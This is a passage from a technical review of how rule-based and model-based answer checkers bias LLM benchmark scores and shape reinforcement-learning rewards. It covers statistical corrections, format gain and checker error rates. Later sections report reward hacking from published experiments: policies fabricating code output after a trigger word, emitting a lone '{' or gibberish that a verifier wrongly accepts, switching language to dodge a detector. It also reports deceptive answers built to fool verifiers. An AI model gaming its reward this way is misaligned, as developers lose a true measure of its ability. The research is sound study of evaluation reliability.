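An auditor who knows a checker's recall and false-positive rate can undo the bias. If x is true accuracy and y is measured accuracy, then y = Rx + f(1 − x), which is the same as f + Jx. Solving for x gives

x = (y − f) / J.

For the worked example, this is (0.485 − 0.0125) / 0.7875 = 0.60. The formula comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and gave the adjustment.

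The correction assumes that R and f, measured on one set of outputs, are the same for the outputs being scored. The proportion of correct answers may differ between the two sets. J must also be nonzero, because the formula divides by it.

Mismatched error rates sometimes produce an impossible estimate of true accuracy. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.0125, for example, the formula converts a measured accuracy of 85 per cent into a true accuracy of 106 per cent. Edwards and colleagues advise against using combinations of error rates that are incompatible with the observed score. Sampling noise can also push an estimate slightly outside the range of 0 to 100 per cent, and an estimate inside that range may still be wrong.

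The correction adds uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV, but the corrected estimate was 2.4 per cent. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from one false positive among 32 people.

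For the worked example, suppose careful readers label 200 further outputs from the same model and find 120 correct, of which the checker credits 96, and 80 incorrect, of which it credits 1. The published variance formulas give these standard errors:

| Estimate of true accuracy | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's score on 1,000 outputs, uncorrected | 48.5% | 1.6 points |
| Share correct among the 200 labelled outputs | 60% | 3.5 points |
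| Rogan-Gladen correction | 60% | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 2.8 points |

The uncorrected score is the most precise of the four but is 11.5 points too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction is no better here than ignoring the checker and reporting the score from the 200 labels. The correction's standard error would fall to 2.9 points with unlimited outputs to score.

Prediction-powered inference, an alternative to the Rogan-Gladen correction, adds to the checker's score the average difference between label and verdict in the labelled sample, which here is 60 − 48.5 = 11.5 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues object that, unlike Rogan-Gladen, it becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different true accuracy from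 the outputs being scored. Both are right. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the model's own outputs, but Rogan-Gladen is better if they were collected earlier on an easier or harder set of questions, provided that the checker's error rates are the same on the outputs being scored.

### The correction in automated evaluation

Recent work applies the correction to language models that judge other models' outputs, but the algebra is the same for a rule-based checker. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations with 1,000 outputs and 200 labels each. Confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, the corrected intervals also covered the true win rates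 of six models at least as often as intended, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the judges tested there was accurate enough for the correction to beat averaging the same number of human votes.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. In that example, the corrected accuracy is zero, and the formula cuts off the interval at zero. For the same judge at a measured accuracy of 50 per cent, 200 labels produce an interval about 21 points wide.

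*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. Its recall was 87.1 per cent and its false-positive rate was 3.2 per cent. The study reports raw and corrected figures together. The correction matters most where matches are rare. A raw match rate of 5 per cent falls to about 2 per cent, but a rate of 20 per cent, roughly the rate between pairs of AI reviewers, stays almost the same because missed matches and false matches cancel out.

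The correction can make a comparison worse if the error rates come from another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with two language models as judges. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it appeared 12.7 and 11.5 points behind in the two judges' raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

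The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen (0.38 and 0.53). Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using each model's own error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but one judge's interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the gap, at about 14 points. On mathematics questions, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67, the true gap was 0.3 points, but using the same error rates for both models still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

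A rule-based checker with a J near 0.79 magnifies a mismatch far less than these judges did, but correcting its score with recall measured on another task can still give the wrong result. The VERL checker in the audit by Huang and colleagues turns a true score of 60 per cent on Skywork-OR1 into about 47 per cent. An auditor who corrected that score with the checker's higher recall on MATH would get 51 per cent and might believe the error was fixed.

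### Whether any F1 threshold is defensible

A high F1 limits the bias on the outputs in the audit. For an F1 of F, the ratio of measured to true accuracy lies between F/(2 − F) and (2 − F)/F. The range is 0.54 to 1.86 at an F1 of 0.70, 0.82 to 1.22 at 0.90, and 0.98 to 1.02 at 0.99. For a model that gets 60 per cent right, measured accuracy can be off by about 1.2 percentage points in either direction even at an F1 of 0.99.

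A fixed F1 threshold for judging faithfulness is hard to defend, because a program that marks every output correct can score highly. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the model's true accuracy x, so its F1 is 2x/(1 + x). That is 0.75 for a model that gets 60 per cent right and 0.97 for one that gets 95 per cent right. On the stronger model, the checker from the worked example has an F1 of 0.89, so a threshold of 0.90 would reject it and accept the program that marks everything correct, whose J is zero. On the datasets that Collot and colleagues examined, the correlation between F1 and J was only 0.56.

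Thresholds make more sense at the extraction level, where returning a string for every output doesn't earn credit unless each string is the stated answer. An F1 of at least 0.95 there is a reasonable first screen, because it guarantees that precision and recall are both above 0.90. The final cut-off must depend on how much error the study can tolerate. In the study with ten wordings per question, the extractor can misread at most about one answer in 200 if false inconsistency is to stay below 5 per cent.

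## When an extractor treats two models differently

An extractor can do well in an audit and still rank two models in the wrong order. An auditor who labels a mixed sample of outputs from several models gets one precision and one recall for all of them, and these averages don't show how often the extractor misses each model's answers.

Suppose the checker from the worked example grades two models on 1,000 questions each. Model X is the one from that example. Model Y is slightly weaker, but it usually ends its answers with the phrase the extractor looks for. The false-positive rate is 0.0125 for both.

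| | True accuracy | Recall | Precision | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 48.5% |
| Model Y | 55% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 52.8% |
| Both together | 57.5% | 0.87 | 0.99 | 50.7% |

The better model, X, scores more than four points below Y, and the precision column does not show the problem. The pooled F1 is also high, at 0.93. If the extractor had a recall of 0.80 on both models, Y would have scored 44.6 per cent and X would have stayed ahead, because a uniform loss shrinks the gap between models without reversing it. With Y's recall at 0.95, X needs a recall above 0.87 to score higher than Y.

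As in Fiedler's test, correcting both scores with shared error rates doesn't help. Using the pooled recall gives X 55 per cent and Y 60, the exact reverse of their true scores. Auditing each model separately would expose the problem with fairly little work. With 200 labelled outputs per model, the interval for recall would run from about 0.72 to 0.86 for X and from about 0.89 to 0.98 for Y.

### Uneven losses across 36 models

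Real models can differ by more than X and Y do. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open-weight models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks. Six were multiple-choice tests, four asked for an answer copied from a passage, and five were in mathematics. They prompted each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They then extracted whatever followed that phrase with a regular expression and checked it by exact match for multiple-choice letters, word overlap for passages, and Math-Verify for mathematics.

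The language model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 labelled every output as correct or incorrect, and these labels served as the ground truth. Eleven people then labelled a random sample, and their 3,212 annotations agreed with the model's labels 97.5 per cent of the time. Labelling errors this rare could hardly explain losses of 20 points or more.

The researchers split each model's loss into parsing failures, where the expression found nothing, and matching failures, where it returned a string that the comparison rule misjudged. These are some of their results, in percentage points, with the average change in rank among the 36 models:

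| Model | Tasks | Change in accuracy | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | Mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 | up 4.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | Passages | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | up 6.5 |
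| Gemma-3 12B | Passages | −27.6 | −0.1 | −27.4 | down 4.2 |

Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points on the passage tasks but still rose in the ranking, because most of the other models lost more. The size of a model's loss alone therefore doesn't show whether the model will move up or down in a ranking.

Coverage doesn't reveal the difference either. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the expression found an answer in every output from Qwen-3 32B, yet the model's measured accuracy dropped by 19.5 points. The checker's verdicts disagreed with the labels on 20.0 per cent of these outputs, so it must have wrongly rejected about 19.75 per cent and wrongly credited about 0.25 per cent. Its recall on Qwen's outputs was therefore 0.80 or lower. For Gemma-3 4B, the verdicts and labels disagreed on only 0.2 per cent of outputs. The checker gave almost no false credit to either model, and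 the difference in recall was at least as large as between X and Y, which also received almost no false credit. Qwen fell about 20 places on this benchmark and Gemma rose three.

The expression keeps everything after "Final answer:", so bold marks or the text of an option probably prevented Qwen's answers from exactly matching a letter. On the MATH benchmark, the expression found nothing in 92.1 per cent of Llama-3 70B's outputs, compared with 18.5 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3 8B. The 70B model dropped 16 places on MATH and 18 on GSM8K. Both sets are large, so the two mathematics sets with only 30 problems each don't account for its fall, even though they count as much as the other three in the averages.

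Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose replacing the rules with a small language model trained to judge whether an answer matches the reference. On multiple-choice tasks, its verdicts agreed with the labels 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 88.8 per cent for the rules. The test favours it somewhat, because Nemotron supplied both the test labels and the labels it was trained on. Its accuracy also varied between the models it judged. On GPQA, it judged 96.7 per cent of Qwen-3 32B's outputs correctly but only 77.7 per cent of OLMo-3 32B's, so a team that switches to a learned judge still needs to audit it separately for each model.

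### A leaderboard scored twice

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how a new answer checker reordered a whole public ranking in February 2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard compared open-weight models on several benchmarks, including 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. The old checker accepted an answer only if it appeared in the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The prompt included five worked examples that ended this way, but many models introduced their answers differently and got no credit.

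Hugging Face replaced this checker with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. Scores on the mathematics benchmark rose by 4.66 points on average, or about 61 more problems per model. The gains were uneven, which changed the ranking. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because DeepSeek models usually write their answers in a LaTeX box that the old checker could not read. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. In the overall ranking, which combines all the benchmarks, the first four places didn't change, but many models further down moved, some by 200 places or more.

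This comparison of two checkers used no human labels, and Hugging Face makes the second checker, Math-Verify. The main correction is almost certainly right, since the old checker returned nothing for the plain sentence "Concluding he has 5 cars" when the 5 was in a box. The exact order of the new top 20 is less certain, because Xin later found that Math-Verify can reject a correct answer over a full stop or a line break, which might again lower some models' scores more than others'. One of Hugging Face's own examples also lists 4 as the value that Math-Verify extracts from a boxed 41, though this may be a typing error.

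### Format gain

Uneven recall also distorts comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning, because training can change where the model writes its answers. Suppose training leaves model X's true accuracy at 60 per cent but teaches it to use the phrase the extractor matches, which raises recall from 0.80 to 0.95. Its measured accuracy rises nine points, from 48.5 to 57.5 per cent, even though it answers no more questions correctly.

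Lyu measured this effect on pairs of released models, each made up of a base model and a model that developers had trained directly from it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The main tests were MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are all multiple choice. They were "out of domain", meaning they covered subjects other than the mathematics the training had rewarded. Lyu generated the outputs once, stored them, and scored them with extractors copied from public repositories. Lyu then rescored the same outputs with a single fixed extractor, which accepts a letter in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is" or "Answer:", or in a few other explicit positions.

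Let acc(M, h) be the accuracy of model M according to a public extractor h, and acc(M, ω) its accuracy according to the fixed extractor ω. Then

reported gain = acc(RL, h) − acc(base, h)

fixed-extractor gain = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

The format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain. Rearranging the terms gives

format gain = [acc(base, ω) − acc(base, h)] − [acc(RL, ω) − acc(RL, h)].

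The first bracket is how many points lower the base model scores with the public extractor than with the fixed extractor, and the second is the same difference for the trained model. If the two differences are equal, the format gain is zero.

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, for example, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's measured accuracy by 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxed answers. With the fixed extractor, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68 per cent of the first figure.

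Four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models showed clear gains that the fixed extractor could also measure. They yielded 46 comparisons, each covering one pair, benchmark, prompt and public extractor. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, but with the fixed extractor it was 4.0. The difference between the two, the format gain, made up 82 per cent of the total reported gain, with a 95 per cent interval of 77 to 87. It arose because the trained models used a box more often. Among outputs that the fixed extractor could read, 66.9 per cent of the trained models' contained a box, against 29.5 per cent of the base models'.

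Lyu also had language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or knowing which model wrote each one. Their readings gave a share of 77 per cent (interval 70 to 85), but the sample is too small to tell whether that really differs from 82 per cent. No person has checked the responses.

The reported gain depends heavily on the extractor. These are four readings of the same ARC-Challenge outputs:

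| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box only | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box, then set phrases in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

Even a 9.8-point gain from training is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Many of the 56 wrote out the whole option on its own line, a format the extractor's rules don't cover. On a sample of 80 of these questions, the language-model readers scored both models at 90 per cent, so training may not have improved the answers at all.

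Applying the same rules to both models does not guarantee the same recall. In a small trial with a Llama-3.1-8B pair, accuracy measured with the fixed extractor fell by 19 points after training. But the extractor could read far fewer of the trained model's answers, and among those it could read, the trained model was slightly more accurate (75.5 against 73.8 per cent). Lyu excluded this pair from the main result, which required the fixed extractor to read at least half of each model's outputs, at rates within 20 points of each other.

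### Limits of the 82 per cent figure

The 82 per cent does not describe any published gain, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied most of the extractors to benchmarks for which their repositories don't use them. Extractors that look for a box first account for 97.6 per cent of the total reported gain. In the comparisons that use Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also reads letters in the text, the format share is 56 per cent. Only one of those comparisons is on MMLU, a benchmark for which the Qwen2.5-Math repository does use the extractor, and its format share is 38 per cent.

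One pair's developers reported that training raised MMLU accuracy from 38.0 to 56.6 per cent, a gain of 18.6 points. On Lyu's MMLU outputs for the same pair, generated with the prompt that asks for a box, the measured change is a gain of 31.8 points with the box-only extractor, a gain of 3.8 with the fixed extractor and a loss of 12.2 with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. None of these matches the published gain, and separating the format gain from the rest of it would require outputs generated under the developers' own settings. Format gain could still affect other published results. In a survey of 18 recent releases, Lyu found 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results, at least 13 of which came from answers extracted from generated text.

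Lyu's choice of comparisons also favours a high share. Lyu counted a comparison only if the public extractor showed a clear gain, which is more likely when that extractor misses many of the base model's answers. The share falls to 79 per cent if every comparison the fixed extractor could read is included, and to 75 per cent if only those with a non-zero reported gain are included. Three of the four pairs, all Qwen, supply 98.5 per cent of the reported gain, and two of those start from the same base model, so the evidence is narrower than the number of pairs suggests.

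The result did not hold for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with a different method. The format share for this pair was 2.1 per cent over nine comparisons, with an interval of −18.5 to 19.9. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40 per cent on this pair would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model already wrote one in 99.2 per cent of its outputs, so training could hardly raise that rate. But the two models also differ from the others in training method and developer, so size may not be the reason.

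The format share can be low even when the public extractor fails to read most answers. Most of the 32B pair's reported gain comes from the prompt that doesn't ask for a boxed answer. Under that prompt, the box-only extractor read at most 3 per cent of the base model's outputs and 12 to 19 per cent of the trained model's. The measured gains were 9.8 to 12.2 points with this extractor and 10.4 to 12.8 with the fixed one, which read most of both models' outputs. The two sets of gains agreed largely by chance, because the box-only extractor missed nearly all of both models' correct answers and lowered their scores by roughly equal amounts.

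On other kinds of benchmark, the share is too unstable to give as a single figure. For multiple-choice mathematics, it is 72 per cent over the ten comparisons with a clear reported gain but about 20 per cent over all readable comparisons. The study therefore can't show whether format gain is specific to subjects outside the training or occurs on multiple-choice questions in general. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, both models already boxed almost every answer, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

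### Is following a format part of the test?

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not affect a measurement of knowledge or reasoning. A defender of strict extractors could argue that a model deserves to lose marks for ignoring a clear instruction.

The reply is partly right when the prompt states the format. In Lyu's study, the base models of the four main pairs wrote a box in only 42.2 per cent of outputs when asked for one. Training made them follow the instruction more often, which some users would value. But better compliance with the format still accounted for 79 per cent of the reported gain under this prompt. A reader would be wrong to take this gain as evidence that mathematical training had improved the models' knowledge of science.

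It is unfair to penalize a model for missing a format that the prompt didn't request. The simple-evals extractor looks for a line beginning "Answer:", which neither of Lyu's prompts requested, and it gave the trained models zero in 14 of the 25 out-of-domain comparisons that the fixed extractor could read. Some models lose marks even when they follow the requested format. One output in *BERT-as-a-Judge* ends, as instructed, with "Final answer:" and the correct number, 45, but the checker rejects it because the number is in a LaTeX box.

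When the format does matter, a strict extractor measures both whether the answer is right and whether the program can read it. If another program will use the outputs through the same extractor, model Y is the better choice, because it gives about 522 readable correct answers per 1,000 questions to X's 480. If people will read the answers, X is better. To make that choice, a reader needs to know the share of answers that are correct and the share of those that are readable (60 and 80 per cent for X, 55 and 95 per cent for Y), not just a single score of 48.5 or 52.8 per cent.

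## Why high precision does not make a reliable reward

Rule-based checkers rarely credit a wrong answer, but that alone doesn't make them a reliable reward. A checker's errors on a benchmark change a published figure, whereas its errors in training change the model, whose outputs the checker then has to judge. A precision of 0.99 doesn't measure how many correct outputs went unrewarded, or predict what the checker will credit once training has changed how the policy writes.

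### From a group of verdicts to an update

Much recent training of this kind uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. As *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes, the checker gives each output in a group (several outputs to the same question) a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

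Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the problem about Ana's tank and the checker marks three correct. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each solution marked correct has an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected solution has an advantage of −0.77. If one of the five rejected solutions is a correct "1/2", it is a false negative, and the update makes it less probable, just as it would a wrong answer.

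If all eight verdicts are the same, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### The signal scales with J

Let R be the checker's recall, f its false-positive rate and x the share of the policy's outputs to a question that are correct. A correct output earns an expected reward of R and an incorrect one earns f, so the average reward is

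Rx + f(1 − x) = f + Jx

where J is R − f. Subtracting this average gives the expected advantage before the division by the standard deviation:

correct output: R − (f + Jx) = J(1 − x)

incorrect output: f − (f + Jx) = −Jx

The gap between the two is J, which is 0.79 for the checker in the worked example. If J is zero, the policy gets no information about which outputs are correct. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

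Precision does not appear in these formulas, and two checkers with the same precision can give signals of very different strength. The checker in the worked example has a recall of 0.80, a false-positive rate of 0.0125 and a precision of 0.99. Suppose a stricter checker credits only a fifth as many correct outputs and a fifth as many incorrect ones. Its precision is still 0.99, but its recall falls to 0.16 and its false-positive rate to 0.0025, so its J is only 0.16.

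A checker with low precision can also give a strong signal. On a question that the policy gets right 1 per cent of the time, the original checker's precision is only 0.39, but its J is 0.79. Correct outputs are 39 times as common among the rewarded outputs as in the whole sample, so the average update still shifts the policy towards them.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the signal again. The checker credits a share q = f + Jx of the outputs, and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(q(1 − q)). Rad and colleagues show that the gap between correct and incorrect outputs becomes J/√(q(1 − q)). The table gives this gap for two checkers with a J of 0.5, as a share of the gap a perfect checker would produce. One checker misses half the correct answers and never credits a wrong one, and the other accepts every correct answer and half the wrong ones.

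| Outputs that are correct | False negatives only (R = 0.5, f = 0) | False positives only (R = 1, f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.69 |

For a given J, false positives weaken the signal more on hard questions, and false negatives weaken it more on easy ones. These are averages for large groups, and the advantages in a group of eight vary a great deal around them.

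The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* uses the same two error rates to correct the reward. Rule-based checkers often violate this assumption because they fail on particular notations. A recall of 0.80 might mean that the checker misses a fifth of the correct answers to every question, or that it accepts every correct answer to four fifths of the questions and none to the rest, perhaps because it can't parse sets. In the second case, J is 1 on most questions and 0 on the others, and the policy learns nothing from the others however long it trains. If the reference answer is wrong, J can be negative for that question, because the checker rejects correct outputs and accepts those that repeat the mistake.

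### Correct answers that earn nothing

The harm from false negatives is most obvious on questions that the policy rarely solves. If the policy solves a question 10 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance that at least one correct attempt earns a reward is 1 − (1 − 0.1R)⁸, where R is the checker's recall. The checkers in this table never accept a wrong answer, so their precision is always 1.

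| Recall | Chance that a correct attempt earns a reward |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 57% |
| 0.80 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 34% |
| 0.11 | 8% |

The last row shows the recall of the extractor that reads only an answer boxed alone on the last line. With that extractor, the policy would learn nothing about this question from eleven of every twelve groups. A developer can make up for low recall with more attempts. At a recall of 0.50, sixteen attempts bring the chance that the policy learns from a group back to 56 per cent, but generating the outputs takes about twice as much compute.

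On easy questions, false negatives give correct outputs different rewards. If the policy always answers a question correctly, a perfect checker gives all eight outputs the same reward and the policy doesn't change. A checker with a recall of 0.80 accepts all eight only 17 per cent of the time. In nearly all the other groups, the algorithm favours some correct outputs over others. If the rejections are random, the resulting updates cancel out on average.

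If the checker always rejects the same notation, repeated updates train the policy to avoid it. Suppose six of the eight correct solutions end in "0.5" and two end in "1/2", which the checker can't match. The six have an advantage of +0.58 each and the two have −1.73, so the policy gradually stops writing fractions. Recall and reward both rise, although the policy is no better at arithmetic. This is one way training could produce the format gain that Lyu measured.

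In an extreme test of this effect, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, this was nearly all correct answers, yet both policies trained with it still improved, though later than they would have with a perfect checker. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to repeat English words in a way that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both policies recovered their accuracy, but neither would suit a developer who wanted readable answers in English.

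### When a rare false positive spreads

An auditor usually measures precision on outputs sampled before training, and training then changes how common each kind of output is. Suppose a checker accepts an output if any number in its last line matches the reference answer. The auditor reads 1,000 outputs to questions that the policy usually gets wrong. Of these, 990 are ordinary attempts. The checker accepts 79 of the 99 attempts that are correct. The other 10 outputs end in a list of possible values instead of an answer, and the checker accepts 5 of them because the list includes the right number.

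Precision is 79/84, or 0.94, and the false-positive rate is 5/901, or 0.6 per cent. But a list earns a reward half the time and an ordinary attempt only 8 per cent of the time, so training makes lists more common. If the policy eventually writes only lists, the checker will credit 500 of every 1,000 outputs and its precision will be zero, even though its rules have not changed.

Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the output is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on the question or on something else in the output. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors. To compare the two kinds, they trained policies to add several decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the right answer. They started with a perfect checker, added one kind of error at a time, and tracked the policy's true accuracy alongside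 the reward. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 per cent.

| Error added to the perfect checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Credits wrong answers near the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
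| Credits any output containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Credits any output containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

When the checker credited near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50 of 500, which left J close to zero. Nearly every output then earned the same reward, so the reward no longer favoured more exact answers. The tolerances in this test were 10 and 100 per cent of the right answer, far looser than the 0.01 per cent that lets Xin's reference cascade accept 10,001 for 10,000. To benefit from so small a tolerance, a policy would have to calculate almost the right answer, so it is much less likely to stall.

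The two trigger words had different effects because the policies used them differently. The policy that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start and then solved the sum normally, mostly correctly. The policy that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up the code's output. In one example, it gives −33.054 when the right answer is 79.637. The checker rewarded such outputs every time, so ordinary solutions scored no higher than them when correct and lower when wrong, and the policy stopped working out the sums.

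Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many short phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mainly on how often the phrase occurred before training and whether outputs containing it were more or less accurate than average. Among phrases associated with wrong answers, common ones led to collapse, while rarer ones mostly disappeared because the policy also received rewards for correct outputs without them.

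The initial error rate was a poor predictor of final accuracy. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker credited by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final accuracy worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the policy into consistently guessing too high or too low, whereas allowing errors on both sides did not push it in either direction.

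The researchers planted these errors by hand, in one arithmetic task and with fairly small models. An ordinary mathematics checker doesn't credit every output that contains a certain word. But models can also exploit errors that nobody planted, including errors in rule-based checkers. *Checking the Checkers*, the survey of errors in training checkers, describes a logic-puzzle checker that tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Models trained on such rewards learned to list the labels instead of working out the rule behind them.

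### Better audit scores, worse training

Besides their audit, Huang and colleagues trained policies with several checkers, using GRPO on the DeepscaleR dataset and starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0 before training and 55.0 after training with Math-Verify, the rule-based checker.

They then built a hybrid that used a small language model to recheck every output Math-Verify rejected. Training with this hybrid gave a score of 57.3, which was 2.3 points higher than with the rules alone, but took 25.7 per cent more training time. Longer training with the rules alone did not close the gap. In general science, where Math-Verify's recall was only 0.47, the hybrid scored 3.6 points higher. Both results suggest that false negatives reduce the trained model's accuracy even when precision is close to 1.

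Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the hybrid's language model with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on sampled outputs that reached the right result. Its precision and recall both rose on the outputs that Math-Verify rejects, but it did worse as a source of rewards. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward shot up while the policy's accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the checker wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text. The best score from this run was 55.6, barely above the rules alone, and even that overstates the checker's performance because it was measured before the collapse. On the Skywork-OR1 dataset, using the trained checker lowered the score from 58.7 to 55.5.

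Huang and colleagues also tested the checkers on wrong answers designed to fool them. The first two columns of figures come from the ordinary audit of outputs that Math-Verify rejects. The last two give the share of deceptive answers that each checker accepted.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Misleading opening phrase | Empty symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | 23.6% |
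| The same model, trained to check answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An auditor who looked only at precision and recall would choose general-verifier over xVerify-3B, although a misleading opening phrase fools general-verifier about a hundred times as often. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to general-verifier writing out its reasoning first, which gives a deceptive answer more chance to influence the verdict, whereas xVerify gives its verdict directly. When they trained a policy with xVerify-3B in place of the hybrid, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training.

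The untrained language model accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, but the policy trained with it never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find it. If so, one training run without exploitation is poor evidence that a checker is safe for a stronger policy.

Math-Verify also showed no sign of exploitation in these runs. It did harm by rejecting correct answers, so the experiment is more direct evidence that rule-based checkers lose signal than that their false positives spread. *Checking the Checkers* argues that audits of fixed outputs may understate how often a policy will produce exploitable false positives during training, but notes that nobody has measured this directly.

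### How much random error training can absorb

Other work finds that training can succeed with a surprisingly inaccurate checker. Rad and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that random errors slow learning without changing its final outcome, as long as J is positive and the policy sometimes produces a correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the checker's verdicts. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

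They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. Their equation gives this factor of two for a checker with a recall of 0.5 and no false positives, when training takes a question from 10 to 90 per cent correct. Reaching 99 per cent from the same starting point takes between four and five times as many steps as with a perfect checker. At 99 per cent, the checker rejects about 50 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the penalty for a mistake is hard to distinguish from the penalties for correct answers.

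Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems, each with three tests. They reversed all the test results for a group of outputs together, with a fixed probability. The scores below are percentages, measured with correct tests on 90 held-out problems and averaged over two late points in training.

| Groups reversed | J | Score | Change in points (95% interval) |
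|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 89.0 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

A loss of 2 points with 30 per cent of the groups reversed is small, although the interval includes a loss twice as large. Reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so the average signal is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2p, where p is the share of groups reversed. This multiplier equals J. The average signal keeps the correct sign as long as fewer than half the groups are reversed.

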